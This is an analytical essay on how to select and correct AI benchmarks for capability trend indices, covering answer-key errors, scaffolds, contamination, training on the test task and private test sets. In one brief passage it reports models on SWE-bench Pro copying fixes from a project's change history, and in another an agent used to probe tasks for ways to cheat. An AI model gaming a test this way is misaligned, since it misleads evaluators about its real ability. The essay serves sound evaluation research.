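Benchmarks often have fewer models in common than the number of published scores suggests. Ho and colleagues tried to compare each of their 38 benchmarks with METR's time horizons, but for 20 of them, fewer than five models had both results. FrontierMath scores seemed to predict the horizons almost perfectly, explaining 97% of the variation, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond. But only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and Ho and colleagues warn that a very close fit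 is easy to get with so few points.

The models that two benchmarks share should also cover a range of ability, because it is hard to estimate a benchmark's slope from models of similar ability. Three older models and three newer ones would be more useful than ten released in the same month.

### Checking that the tasks represent the skill

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% included a definition of the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% included evidence of construct validity, and just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

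These figures describe academic benchmarks up to 2024. The review left out tests that companies released without peer review, so the figures may not hold for the benchmarks that dominate current announcements. When two experts read the same paper, they agreed only moderately. The review still suggests some practical checks, such as asking how a benchmark's makers chose its items. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so scores on them don't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

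Benchmark names are often broader than the tasks behind them. Despite its general name, SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks drawn from real bug reports in 12 public Python projects. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. Annotators judged that an engineer who knew the code could fix 39% of the bugs in under 15 minutes and another 52% in under an hour, and that only three would take more than four hours. The benchmark can show trends in how well models fix small bugs in well-known Python code, but claims about designing new systems need other evidence.

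The automated tests can also set a lower standard than the job requires. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing who had written them. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and approved only 68% of them, although the projects had accepted them all years earlier. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%.

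Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. Scores based on their decisions averaged 24 points lower than the benchmark scores. Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the bug or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because a human developer would normally get feedback and a chance to revise.

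A constant gap of 24 points would not distort a trend, since it would lower the line without changing its slope. METR found that scores based on the maintainers' decisions also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but this result is much weaker. It was significant only at the 10% level, and the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a very wide margin of error, when METR included only models that were the best at their release.

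Choosing one benchmark for each ability doesn't guarantee variety. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that those labelled "reasoning" often ranked models in much the same order as those labelled "knowledge". Sometimes benchmarks with the same answer format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks with the same label. An analyst should look at what the model has to do and how the test is scored, and treat the label as a rough guide.

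### Why answer errors matter more for reasoning

A reasoning task usually has one correct answer, so a model can't honestly pass a task whose answer key is wrong. These errors distort comparisons more as models improve. Suppose 10% of the answer keys are wrong and models get no points on those items. A model that would score 10% on a flawless test scores 9%, and one that would score 50% scores 45%. On the ECI's logistic scale, the measured gap between these two models is still 96% of the true gap. But models that would score 90% and 99% now score 81% and 89%, and the measured gap is only 27% of the true one. Progress therefore appears to slow even if it continues at the same pace.

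Reasoning benchmarks for frontier models are especially prone to such errors because very few people can check them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest ones take days. A reviewer must repeat much of that work to confirm an answer independently. Although expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, a large share still contained errors.

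Models became good enough to expose some errors. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, Epoch AI found issues with two FrontierMath Tier 4 problems. The model should have received credit for both, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that several other scores needed correcting. Epoch AI later used AI to help review the whole benchmark, with a thorough human review to follow.

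That work ended with the release of version 2 on 12 June.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Epoch AI had corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%), more than the one-third that the AI-assisted review had flagged in May.

The errors had also made the benchmark appear to have more room left than it did. They had lowered the practical maximum on the original Tiers 1–3 to 57%, so GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 50% was already about 88% of the maximum. A trend line based on the raw scores would soon have gone flat.

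Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores across models but left the rankings broadly similar. The old version was therefore still usable for ranking models' mathematical ability, but much less so for measuring how fast models were improving. Errors in other benchmarks may affect rankings more. Researchers interviewed in Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* warn that faulty questions can promote weak models and penalise better ones, for example when a weaker model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer key.

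Software benchmark tests that are too strict reject correct solutions, just as a wrong answer key would, while tests that are too lax accept bad code and raise the score. Terminal-Bench, which gives agents command-line tasks, shows how hard it is to avoid these errors. Its makers spent an average of three hours of human review on each task and had an AI agent look for ways to cheat. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate how thoroughly the tests checked each solution. The model gave low or middling ratings to 15 tasks, and Gabor's manual review found problems in 13 of them.

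Tasks that no model has solved are a good place to look for errors, because models fail tasks whose reference answer is wrong as well as tasks that are very hard. Brand and Denain found 85 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that none of five leading agents had solved. They examined 40 of these and judged 14 (35%) invalid, though they estimated that only 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was invalid. OpenAI's later audit found considerably more. An analyst who counts every unsolved task as room for improvement will therefore tend to overestimate how long a benchmark can last.

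### Why scaffold and budget matter more for software

The scaffold, meaning the software around the model, has little effect on a reasoning benchmark, where the model reads a question and returns an answer. It matters more on a software task, which can take dozens of steps, because it determines which tools the model has, how much of a file the model sees at once and when the model must stop. One unsuitable tool can ruin an attempt. In their own runs, Brand and Denain saw some models fail tasks because those models often couldn't call the tools provided.

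Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tested how much prompts, sampling settings and scaffolds affect scores. On GPQA Diamond, different prompts and sampling settings moved the average score of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss between 74% and 80%. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so chance alone could explain that difference. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

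The test computer's memory can affect a benchmark score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six hardware settings. Under the strictest limits, a task ended if it exceeded its memory allowance even briefly, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of such technical faults. Raising the limits to three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes on tasks the model would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the extra memory also let the model solve tasks in new ways, such as installing large statistics packages instead of writing the mathematics itself. With no limits, the score was six points higher than under the strictest limits.

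| Change in the test conditions | Benchmark | Effect on the score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and sampling settings, gpt-oss | GPQA Diamond | 74% to 80%, not significant | Epoch AI |
| Scaffold, GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified | up to 11% | Epoch AI |
| Scaffold, Kimi K2 Thinking | SWE-bench Verified | up to 15% | Epoch AI |
| Scaffold, DeepSeek R1-0528 | SWE-bench Verified | 33% to 57.6% | Brand and Denain |
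| Hardware limits, Claude | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 points | Anthropic |
| Five times the memory, Claude | SWE-bench | 1.5 points | Anthropic |

Anthropic advises scepticism about gaps of less than three points unless the test conditions match, and many leaderboard gaps are smaller than that. DeepSeek's case is extreme because the lower score comes from Epoch AI's scaffold and the higher one from DeepSeek's own report, but it shows the risk of combining scores from different sources.

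Reasoning tests can have this problem too. Astra, for example, got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. But that benchmark requires the model to act over many moves, and the number of steps seems to matter more than the subject.

Improving the scaffold can also distort a trend. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its SWE-bench Verified scaffold, test environment and token limits, and scores rose significantly. Models now reach the token limits only in unusual cases, such as getting stuck in a loop. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch re-evaluated key models and now shows only results from the new version in its main chart, which keeps the upgrade from looking like progress in AI.

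Epoch AI describes two reasonable ways to test agents. Using a standard scaffold for every model makes comparison easier, but it may underrate a model whose developer trained it on different tools. Testing leading products such as Claude Code gives a better idea of what the best systems can do, but it mixes improvements in the model with improvements in the product. Either method can produce a useful trend if the analyst uses it throughout.

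The company that hosts an open-weight model is another source of error. Epoch AI saw hosts cut off answers, return empty ones or ignore settings, and these problems were worse for newer models. A score from the week of release may therefore be too low, which would make open models seem further behind than they are.

### Independence, duplication, cost and timing

Whether scoring is independent depends on the grading method as well as on whether the developer is involved. Some benchmarks use a second language model to grade answers, and Epoch AI notes that the choice of grader can have a sizable effect on scores. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, use neither a grader nor an answer key. Models must write their proof or disproof of each open conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. People still have to translate each conjecture into Lean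 correctly.

Benchmarks with different names can share questions. Bean and colleagues found that 43% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused data from earlier ones. Before adding a benchmark, an analyst should therefore find out where its questions came from, to avoid counting the same skill twice.

Cost limits how many models a benchmark can cover. GPQA Diamond is cheap enough for Epoch AI to run it 16 times on most models and average the results. FrontierMath Erdős allows $300 for each of its 68 problems, so one full evaluation can cost up to $20,400. Its first release covered five AI systems. An expensive benchmark can still be worth including, but the budget should cover several years of new models as well as the first round.

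The last question, about choosing before seeing the results, is the easiest to neglect. METR's comparison of maintainers' decisions with automated tests shows how much freedom an analyst has to choose after seeing them. Each row below shows how much faster benchmark scores rose than scores based on the maintainers' decisions.

| Choice of data | Difference in points per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
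| All five models, adjusted for human approval rate | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Only models that were the best at release | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| All five models, unadjusted | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Only the scikit-learn project | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Only the Sphinx project | 21.4 | 7.6 |

METR published all of its results and described the evidence as weak. Reporting only the Sphinx result would have supported the claim that benchmarks exaggerate progress, and reporting only scikit-learn would have supported the opposite. An analyst building an index can similarly guard against selective reporting by writing down the inclusion rules in advance and publishing the results of any benchmark that is dropped later.

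### The criteria applied to eight benchmarks

The table applies the criteria to eight well-known or new benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has expert-written questions from many academic fields, and ARC-AGI-2 has visual puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from a few examples. The scores are high results reported in 2026, and a dash marks a missing score.

| Benchmark | High score | Main strength for a trend | Main weakness |
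|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | Real bug reports and scores for many models | Little room, mostly small fixes, faulty tests |
| Terminal-Bench | 57.9% (version 4.0) | Room for improvement on multi-step tasks | Scores depend on hardware, and new versions need new links |
| METR's task suite | At least 16 hours | Results in a unit that people understand | Too few very long tasks for the newest models |
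| GPQA Diamond | – | Cheap, widely used, little affected by prompts | Only 198 questions, in multiple-choice format |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | Wide range of subjects | Exam questions, with answers that few people can check |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (version 2) | 97.6% | Corrected answers and the same budget for every model | Saturated, with only 41 unpublished problems |
| ARC-AGI-2 | – | Needs little specialist knowledge | Far from paid work, and similar to ARC-AGI-1 |
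| FrontierMath Erdős | 3% | Computer-checked proofs and a fixed budget | Almost no history and expensive to run |

None of the eight meets every criterion. SWE-bench Verified is still useful for comparing models from 2024 and 2025, most of which scored in the middle of its range, but it can't show how much better the next models are. Terminal-Bench has more room for scores to rise, but the ECI currently uses version 2.0, so results from version 4.0 would need their own linking models. METR's scale isn't capped at 100%, but it can only measure as far as the length of its tasks allows, and METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable.

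Almost any lab can run GPQA Diamond, so it connects many models from different years, but it has too few questions to separate models with similar scores well. A single run scoring 77% has a standard error of about three percentage points from chance alone. FrontierMath Erdős can't separate most current models at all because its problems are too hard for them.

### Where the criteria conflict

A widely used benchmark provides the overlap needed for linking, but it also becomes a target. Bean and colleagues describe how this can happen without bad faith. When many researchers try to improve on the same test, they keep the techniques that suit it, and scores gradually overstate the underlying skill. One way to manage this is to pair a popular benchmark with a less prominent test of the same skill. If scores on the popular one rise much faster, targeting is a likely explanation, although a difference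 in difficulty could have the same effect.

An unsaturated benchmark often has no score history. Astra solved two problems on FrontierMath Erdős, a score of 3%. Under Epoch AI's rules, that wouldn't count towards the four informative scores a model needs. The benchmark can't contribute much to a trend until several models score above 10%. But if analysts wait until then to start testing, developers may have withdrawn the older models needed for comparison. It makes sense to run a promising benchmark early, save the results and give it weight in the trend only once its scores are informative.

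Correcting a benchmark's errors can also damage continuity. When Epoch AI released version 2 of FrontierMath, scores from the old version were no longer directly comparable, and it had to retest a selection of notable models. Its index keeps both versions, with the old scores rescaled, so that models without a new score aren't dropped. The rescaling is approximate, but it preserves more of the history than deleting the old results would.

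More realistic grading costs more. METR's maintainers applied a standard much closer to real work than automated tests do, but they covered only 95 tasks and five models, and nobody could hire them for every new release. As a cheaper compromise, an analyst can use automated scores for the trend and have experts review a sample of solutions every year or so. If the gap between the two stays constant, the automated scores still give the right slope, and if it widens, the analyst knows how much of the apparent progress to discount.

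## How contamination, targeting and selective reporting distort a trend

A benchmark with correct answer keys and fair tests can still make a model look better than it is. The model may have seen the answers, its developer may have trained it for that kind of test, or the developer may have published only the flattering results. This distorts a trend if the overstatement grows over time.

### How each mechanism raises a score

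Suppose a model can solve 50% of a benchmark's tasks unaided, and contamination has let it memorise the answers to a random tenth of all the tasks. It would have solved half of the memorised tasks anyway, so its score rises by 5 points. A model that can solve 10% of the tasks unaided gains 9 points, and one that can solve 90% gains 1 point. If all models had memorised the same share, contamination would therefore raise weak models' scores most and make progress look slower. It makes progress look faster when newer models have memorised enough extra answers to outweigh this effect.

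Answers can also leak during the test, even to a model that never saw the benchmark in training. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check by Aleithan and colleagues, who found that in 32.67% of successful SWE-bench solutions, the bug report or its comments already contained the fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified with longer tasks, because some models copied fixes from the project's change history.

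Targeting raises a score through practice. A model trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions may learn some of the subject, but it also learns how to choose between four lettered options, a skill of little use outside multiple-choice tests.

Selective reporting can make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks, and each gives an estimate of the model's capability with a random error of 0.2 units. If the developer publishes only the five highest results, their average will be about 0.15 units too high. If the developer runs 20 benchmarks and publishes the best five, the average will be about 0.24 units too high. The bias can therefore grow simply because there are more benchmarks to choose from.

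### What inflation does to a slope

Inflation here means measured capability minus true capability. The measured slope equals the true slope plus the yearly change in inflation. The table assumes that true capability rises by 1.0 unit a year.

| Case | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | Rise in year 1 | Rise in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inflation | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Constant inflation of 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
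| Inflation grows to 0.3 in year 1, then stays there | 0 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Inflation grows to 0.3 in year 1, then a clean benchmark replaces the old one | 0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Constant score inflation does not change the measured rate of progress, but growing inflation adds 30% to it in the first year. When the inflation stops growing, progress seems to slow, although true capability is rising as fast as before.

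Replacing the inflated benchmark with a clean one produces an even larger apparent slowdown, from 1.3 to 0.7. The average over both years is correct, but an analyst who compared the two years would conclude that the rate of progress had nearly halved. Retesting some older models on the new benchmark avoids this mistake.

An index fitted with item response theory has some protection. If every model gains 0.3 units on one benchmark, its scores look exactly like those of a benchmark that is 0.3 units easier:

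σ(α(C + 0.3 − D)) = σ(α(C − (D − 0.3)))

If one benchmark's scores are inflated equally for all models, the fit gives that benchmark a lower difficulty, and the other benchmarks keep the capability estimates in place. If the inflation grows in proportion to capability, the fit similarly gives the benchmark a steeper slope. This protection fails if most benchmarks are inflated together, or if the inflation affects one developer's models more than another's.

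### GSM1k, a rewritten arithmetic test

One way to measure inflation is to write a new test that closely matches the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K at the data company Scale AI, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without using a language model. The company did not publish them at first.

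This method works only if the two tests are equally hard. When 19 people tried to pick out the one new problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. Two language models trained only on data from before GSM8K's release also did about equally well on both tests.

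Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families showed a gap at almost every model size. Several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also showed one. Frontier models showed little or no gap, so a trend based on them would have been roughly right. A trend based on small open models could have exaggerated their progress.

Memorised problems explained only part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, which tends to be higher for familiar text. Its rank correlation with the gap was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest gaps assigned the text a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models, whose training data included a few GSM8K problems, had almost no gap. Developers may also have trained on similar problems or chosen the version of a model that did best on GSM8K.

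Even the models with the most inflated scores could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of it. The GSM1k results cover simple arithmetic and models up to mid-2024, so the reassuring result for frontier models may not hold for later models or harder tests.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated faulty tasks and contamination as possible causes.

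OpenAI audited the 138 problems (27.6% of the benchmark) that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require details that the task description doesn't mention | 35.5% |
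| Tests check for functions that the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests require a function named `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a model that fixes the bug with a differently named function fails.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, which were ones o3 found hard. OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. If no model could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. But a model that scored 93.9%, as reported in 2026, failed only about 30 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82. It may have learned the missing details in training or guessed them from the surrounding code, or the reviewers may have been too strict.

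OpenAI has some evidence that GPT-5.2 was exposed to benchmark material in training. The model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description didn't specify. GPT-5.2 mentioned this parameter in its written reasoning, along with roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 had the task and its reference fix, and could vary its questions over 15 turns. Another model judged how much the answers revealed, and OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5 had itself revealed too much.

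All three models had memorized details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a fragment of the task description, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and fix from its ID number alone.

These examples are convincing evidence that the models had seen some tasks or their source code, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model had seen or how many points this added to its score. OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure is plausible, but the published figures don't establish it. OpenAI also ran the investigation itself, on a benchmark it had helped create, using its own model to ask the questions.

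### How much do coding models remember?

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tried to measure this by giving models a task's ID and a few pieces of the bug report, without access to the code. Every model tested showed signs of prior knowledge on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and could recall parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%.

The 18% is stronger evidence, because a good programmer can often guess which file a bug is in. *Cross-Context Verification* cites work by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% for files outside it. Much of what looks like memory could therefore be informed guessing.

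*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates the effect of contamination on scores by removing tasks flagged as contaminated. The ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified lost up to 11.8% of their scores, which would be about 9 points for a model at 75%. On Multi-SWE-bench, which covers other programming languages, the largest loss was 55.9%. These figures would overstate the effect if the flagged tasks were also easier than the others.

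The losses on SWE-bench Verified were below 10% for bugs that take a person less than an hour and above 20% for bugs that take one to four hours. If models rely more on memory for hard bugs, their scores will become more inflated as they begin to solve those bugs, and the trend will be too steep. But the software developers who annotated the benchmark estimated that only about 42 of its 500 bugs take one to four hours, so a few tasks could change this result.

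Models also differ in how much public code they reproduce. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had models write whole programs from a specification, then measured what share of the 12-token stretches in each model's code also appeared in the public original. The share was above 50% on 24 to 30 tasks for Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, but on none for eight other models. Copied code doesn't prove that a score is inflated, but the difference between developers is large, and an index can't correct for it by treating the benchmark as easier for everyone.

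Some newer benchmarks show much less copying, even though their solutions are public. *DDBench* (2026), which tests debugging in systems that run across several computers, compared 204 successful fixes with the originals. Of these, 44 shared no lines with the original, and another 102 had only partial or no overlap in structure. *SWE Atlas* (2026) ran a similar check on code-reorganising and test-writing tasks and also found little sign of copying. Neither result rules out contamination, since a model can remember the idea behind a fix and write different code.

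Developers can remove suspicious tasks before they report a score. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.7 on three versions of SWE-bench. Screening makes the score more credible, but an analyst who compares it with unscreened scores for older models is in effect switching from an inflated benchmark to a cleaner one partway through the trend.

### The replacement also had faults

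In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's contamination check had found fewer and milder cases on that benchmark, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. Over eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each one.

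| Review | Faulty tasks | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents with a researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
| Software engineers | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two results. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any faults among them would raise the total. The engineers were supposed to form their own view before looking at the automatic analysis, but they still saw it, so their judgments were not fully independent.

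*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole benchmark, which found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's total of 34.1% is higher partly because it also includes tasks with tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers gave this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Without those tasks, OpenAI's total falls to 24.7%, close to the top of the audit's range.

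Strict tests lower scores and weak ones raise them, so these faults can affect the trend in either direction. If models learn the unstated requirements of strict tests from public code, their scores can rise without any improvement in programming. The July audit included no new check for contamination, so it can't show how much of the 57-point rise came from contamination.

### Training for the test task

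Targeting is harder to detect than contamination because there may be no copied item to find. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) avoided this problem in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* by giving every model the same extra training and then comparing them again.

They studied 56 base models, meaning models that have not yet had the further training that turns them into chatbots. They divided these into models trained before and after November 2023, when developers had begun to describe adding test-like material to their training data. Their statistical model was

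accuracy = chance level + gain from computing power + θN

where N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones. The number θ (theta) is therefore the average lead of newer models over older ones that used the same computing power for training.

Newer models led older ones by 7 points on the general-knowledge test MMLU and by 19 points on the mathematics test GSM8K. All the models were then trained on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions before a second MMLU test, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before a second GSM8K test. The older models improved much more, and the newer models no longer had a significant lead.

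A further experiment changed the question format. In the completion format, the tester checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, two older question sets, normally use this format.

| Benchmark and format | Lead of newer models at equal computing power |
|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 7 points |
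| MMLU, completion | Not significant |
| ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, completion | Not significant |
| ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, multiple choice | Similar to the MMLU lead |

Whether the newer models led depended on the question format, although the questions tested the same knowledge. Memorising the questions can't easily explain this. The newer models seem mainly to have been better at multiple-choice tests.

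Giving every model the same practice also changed the rankings. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved by 21. The improvement since November 2023 in the best scores at each level of computing power shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

This doesn't mean that AI progress as a whole was six times slower than it looked. The comparison holds computing power fixed, but developers were also training larger models on more data. It covers models with up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so it offers little evidence about the largest commercial systems. For a task such as fixing bugs, practicing the test task may also be much the same as learning the job.

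The result is probably a real example of growing score inflation. Developers adopted test-like training over a fairly short period, which made newer models look better than older ones. Once all developers train this way, the inflation may stop growing, and an analyst could mistake the end of this one-time gain for a slowdown in AI progress. Giving every model the same practice before testing would correct for the inflation, but an outside analyst often can't retrain a commercial model or get suitable practice data.

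### Benchmarks that developers report and those they don't

Epoch AI acknowledges that its index can overestimate some models if developers optimise them for particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks that developers report with those they don't. They counted a benchmark as reported if at least one of eight large AI developers had ever published a score on it. The reported benchmarks included SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, but not WeirdML or SimpleBench.

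Reported benchmarks tend to be older and easier, so Ho and colleagues used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards. This left nine reported benchmarks, which they compared with the ten unreported ones that had scores for the most models. They estimated every model's capability separately from each group. To put both estimates on the same scale, they included one benchmark in both groups, and they repeated the analysis with different benchmarks in that role.

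On average, models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about 3 points on the ECI scale. At the paper's rate of 0.55 units a year, this is slightly more than a fifth of a year's progress, or about two and a half months, rather than the sixth of a year given in the paper.

To see whether chance could explain the gap, Ho and colleagues repeatedly divided the benchmarks into two random groups and measured the gap between the groups. The p-value is the share of random divisions that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the shared benchmark, and averaged 0.22. All of these values are above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the test found no clear evidence of targeting or selective reporting.

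However, it can't exclude a modest effect. With so few benchmarks, the gap would probably have been significant only at about 0.2 units or more, which is at least four months of progress. Developers may also have targeted skills that both groups of benchmarks test. And if all models gained equally on the reported benchmarks, the fit would have treated those benchmarks as easier and shown no gap.

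The test also measures the gap at only one point, so it doesn't show how the gap changed. A constant gap of 0.12 units would not affect the slope, but if the gap had built up over two years, it would have added 0.06 units a year to a measured rate of 0.55. An analyst could check this by repeating the comparison separately for older and newer models, if enough of them had scores in both groups.

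## Private benchmarks: what secrecy protects and what it costs

Keeping benchmark items unpublished guards well against copying, but most hidden items still reach someone outside the team that wrote them. Mistakes in the benchmark are also harder to find when fewer people see the items.

### Who can see the items

| Form of secrecy | Example | Who can see the items |
|---|---|---|
| Fully private set | ARC-AGI-2 private set, 120 tasks | A few trusted parties |
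| Semi-private set | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private set, 120 tasks | The organisers, and model providers during tests |
| Public set with a hidden part | SWE-bench Pro, 731 public and 858 held-out tasks | Everyone for the public part, the maker for the rest |
| Purchased private code | SWE-bench Pro's commercial set, 276 tasks | The maker, the startups that sold the code, and model providers during tests |
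| Developer's internal suite | The benchmarks behind Anthropic's index | The company that builds the models |

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, which include a semi-private and a private test set. According to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the semi-private tasks carry some risk of leakage, while the private set is "theoretically free from leakage". The foundation uses the private set to decide its prize competition, where entrants submit programs for the organisers to run. Companies such as OpenAI don't hand over their models, so the foundation tests those models on the semi-private set.

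*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes how Scale AI built its three sets. The public and held-out tasks come from open-source projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. Deng and colleagues expected these licences to deter companies from training on the code, but the protection is weak, since OpenAI later found some contamination in the public tasks. The held-out tasks have the same weakness, because the original code and its fixes are on the internet and only the choice and wording of the tasks are secret. Scale AI avoided this problem in the commercial set by buying private code from startups.

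Two models have scores on both the public and the commercial set.

| Model | Public set | Commercial set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 41.8% | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 9.1% |

Contamination can't be assumed to explain the whole drop. Deng and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of company code, and the public and commercial results may come from different rounds of testing. The public results include Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out in October 2025, after the paper's stated model cut-off of 18 September. The commercial results include no model that recent. When the benchmark appeared, the best public score was 23.3%, only 5.5 points above the best commercial score of 17.8%.

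In FrontierMath, "held out" means different things in different tiers. Epoch AI withheld both the questions and the solutions of held-out Tier 4 problems from OpenAI, but in Tiers 1–3 it withheld only the solutions. Before the June 2026 corrections, OpenAI could read all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3 and had the solutions to 237 of them, according to Epoch AI. A company with the questions could hire mathematicians to work out the missing solutions.

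### How hidden items get out

A provider may store the questions that testers send to its servers. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) reviewed published research to estimate how much test data academics had sent to OpenAI's models under terms that allowed the company to train on it. The paper calls this "indirect data leaking".

The main defence against leaks is a contract. The testing policy in ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* requires every provider to agree not to store the questions, a condition known as zero data retention. The foundation acknowledges that some tasks may still leak over time. It also leaves web search off, because a model's searches could expose the puzzles online. Epoch AI allowed web search when it compared high-compute systems on FrontierMath Tier 4, reasoning that the problems weren't online and that looking up mathematics papers was fair.

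Testers can choose whose servers run an open-weight model. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on the servers of another company, Fireworks, for data security. The servers returned so many errors that Epoch AI scored the model on only 100 randomly chosen problems from the 290 in Tiers 1–3.

The people who write the items can also leak them. FrontierMath's contributors signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to email the problems or put them in online editors such as Overleaf, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. These rules protect the text of the problems, but a contributor could still write similar ones later for a company that sells training data.

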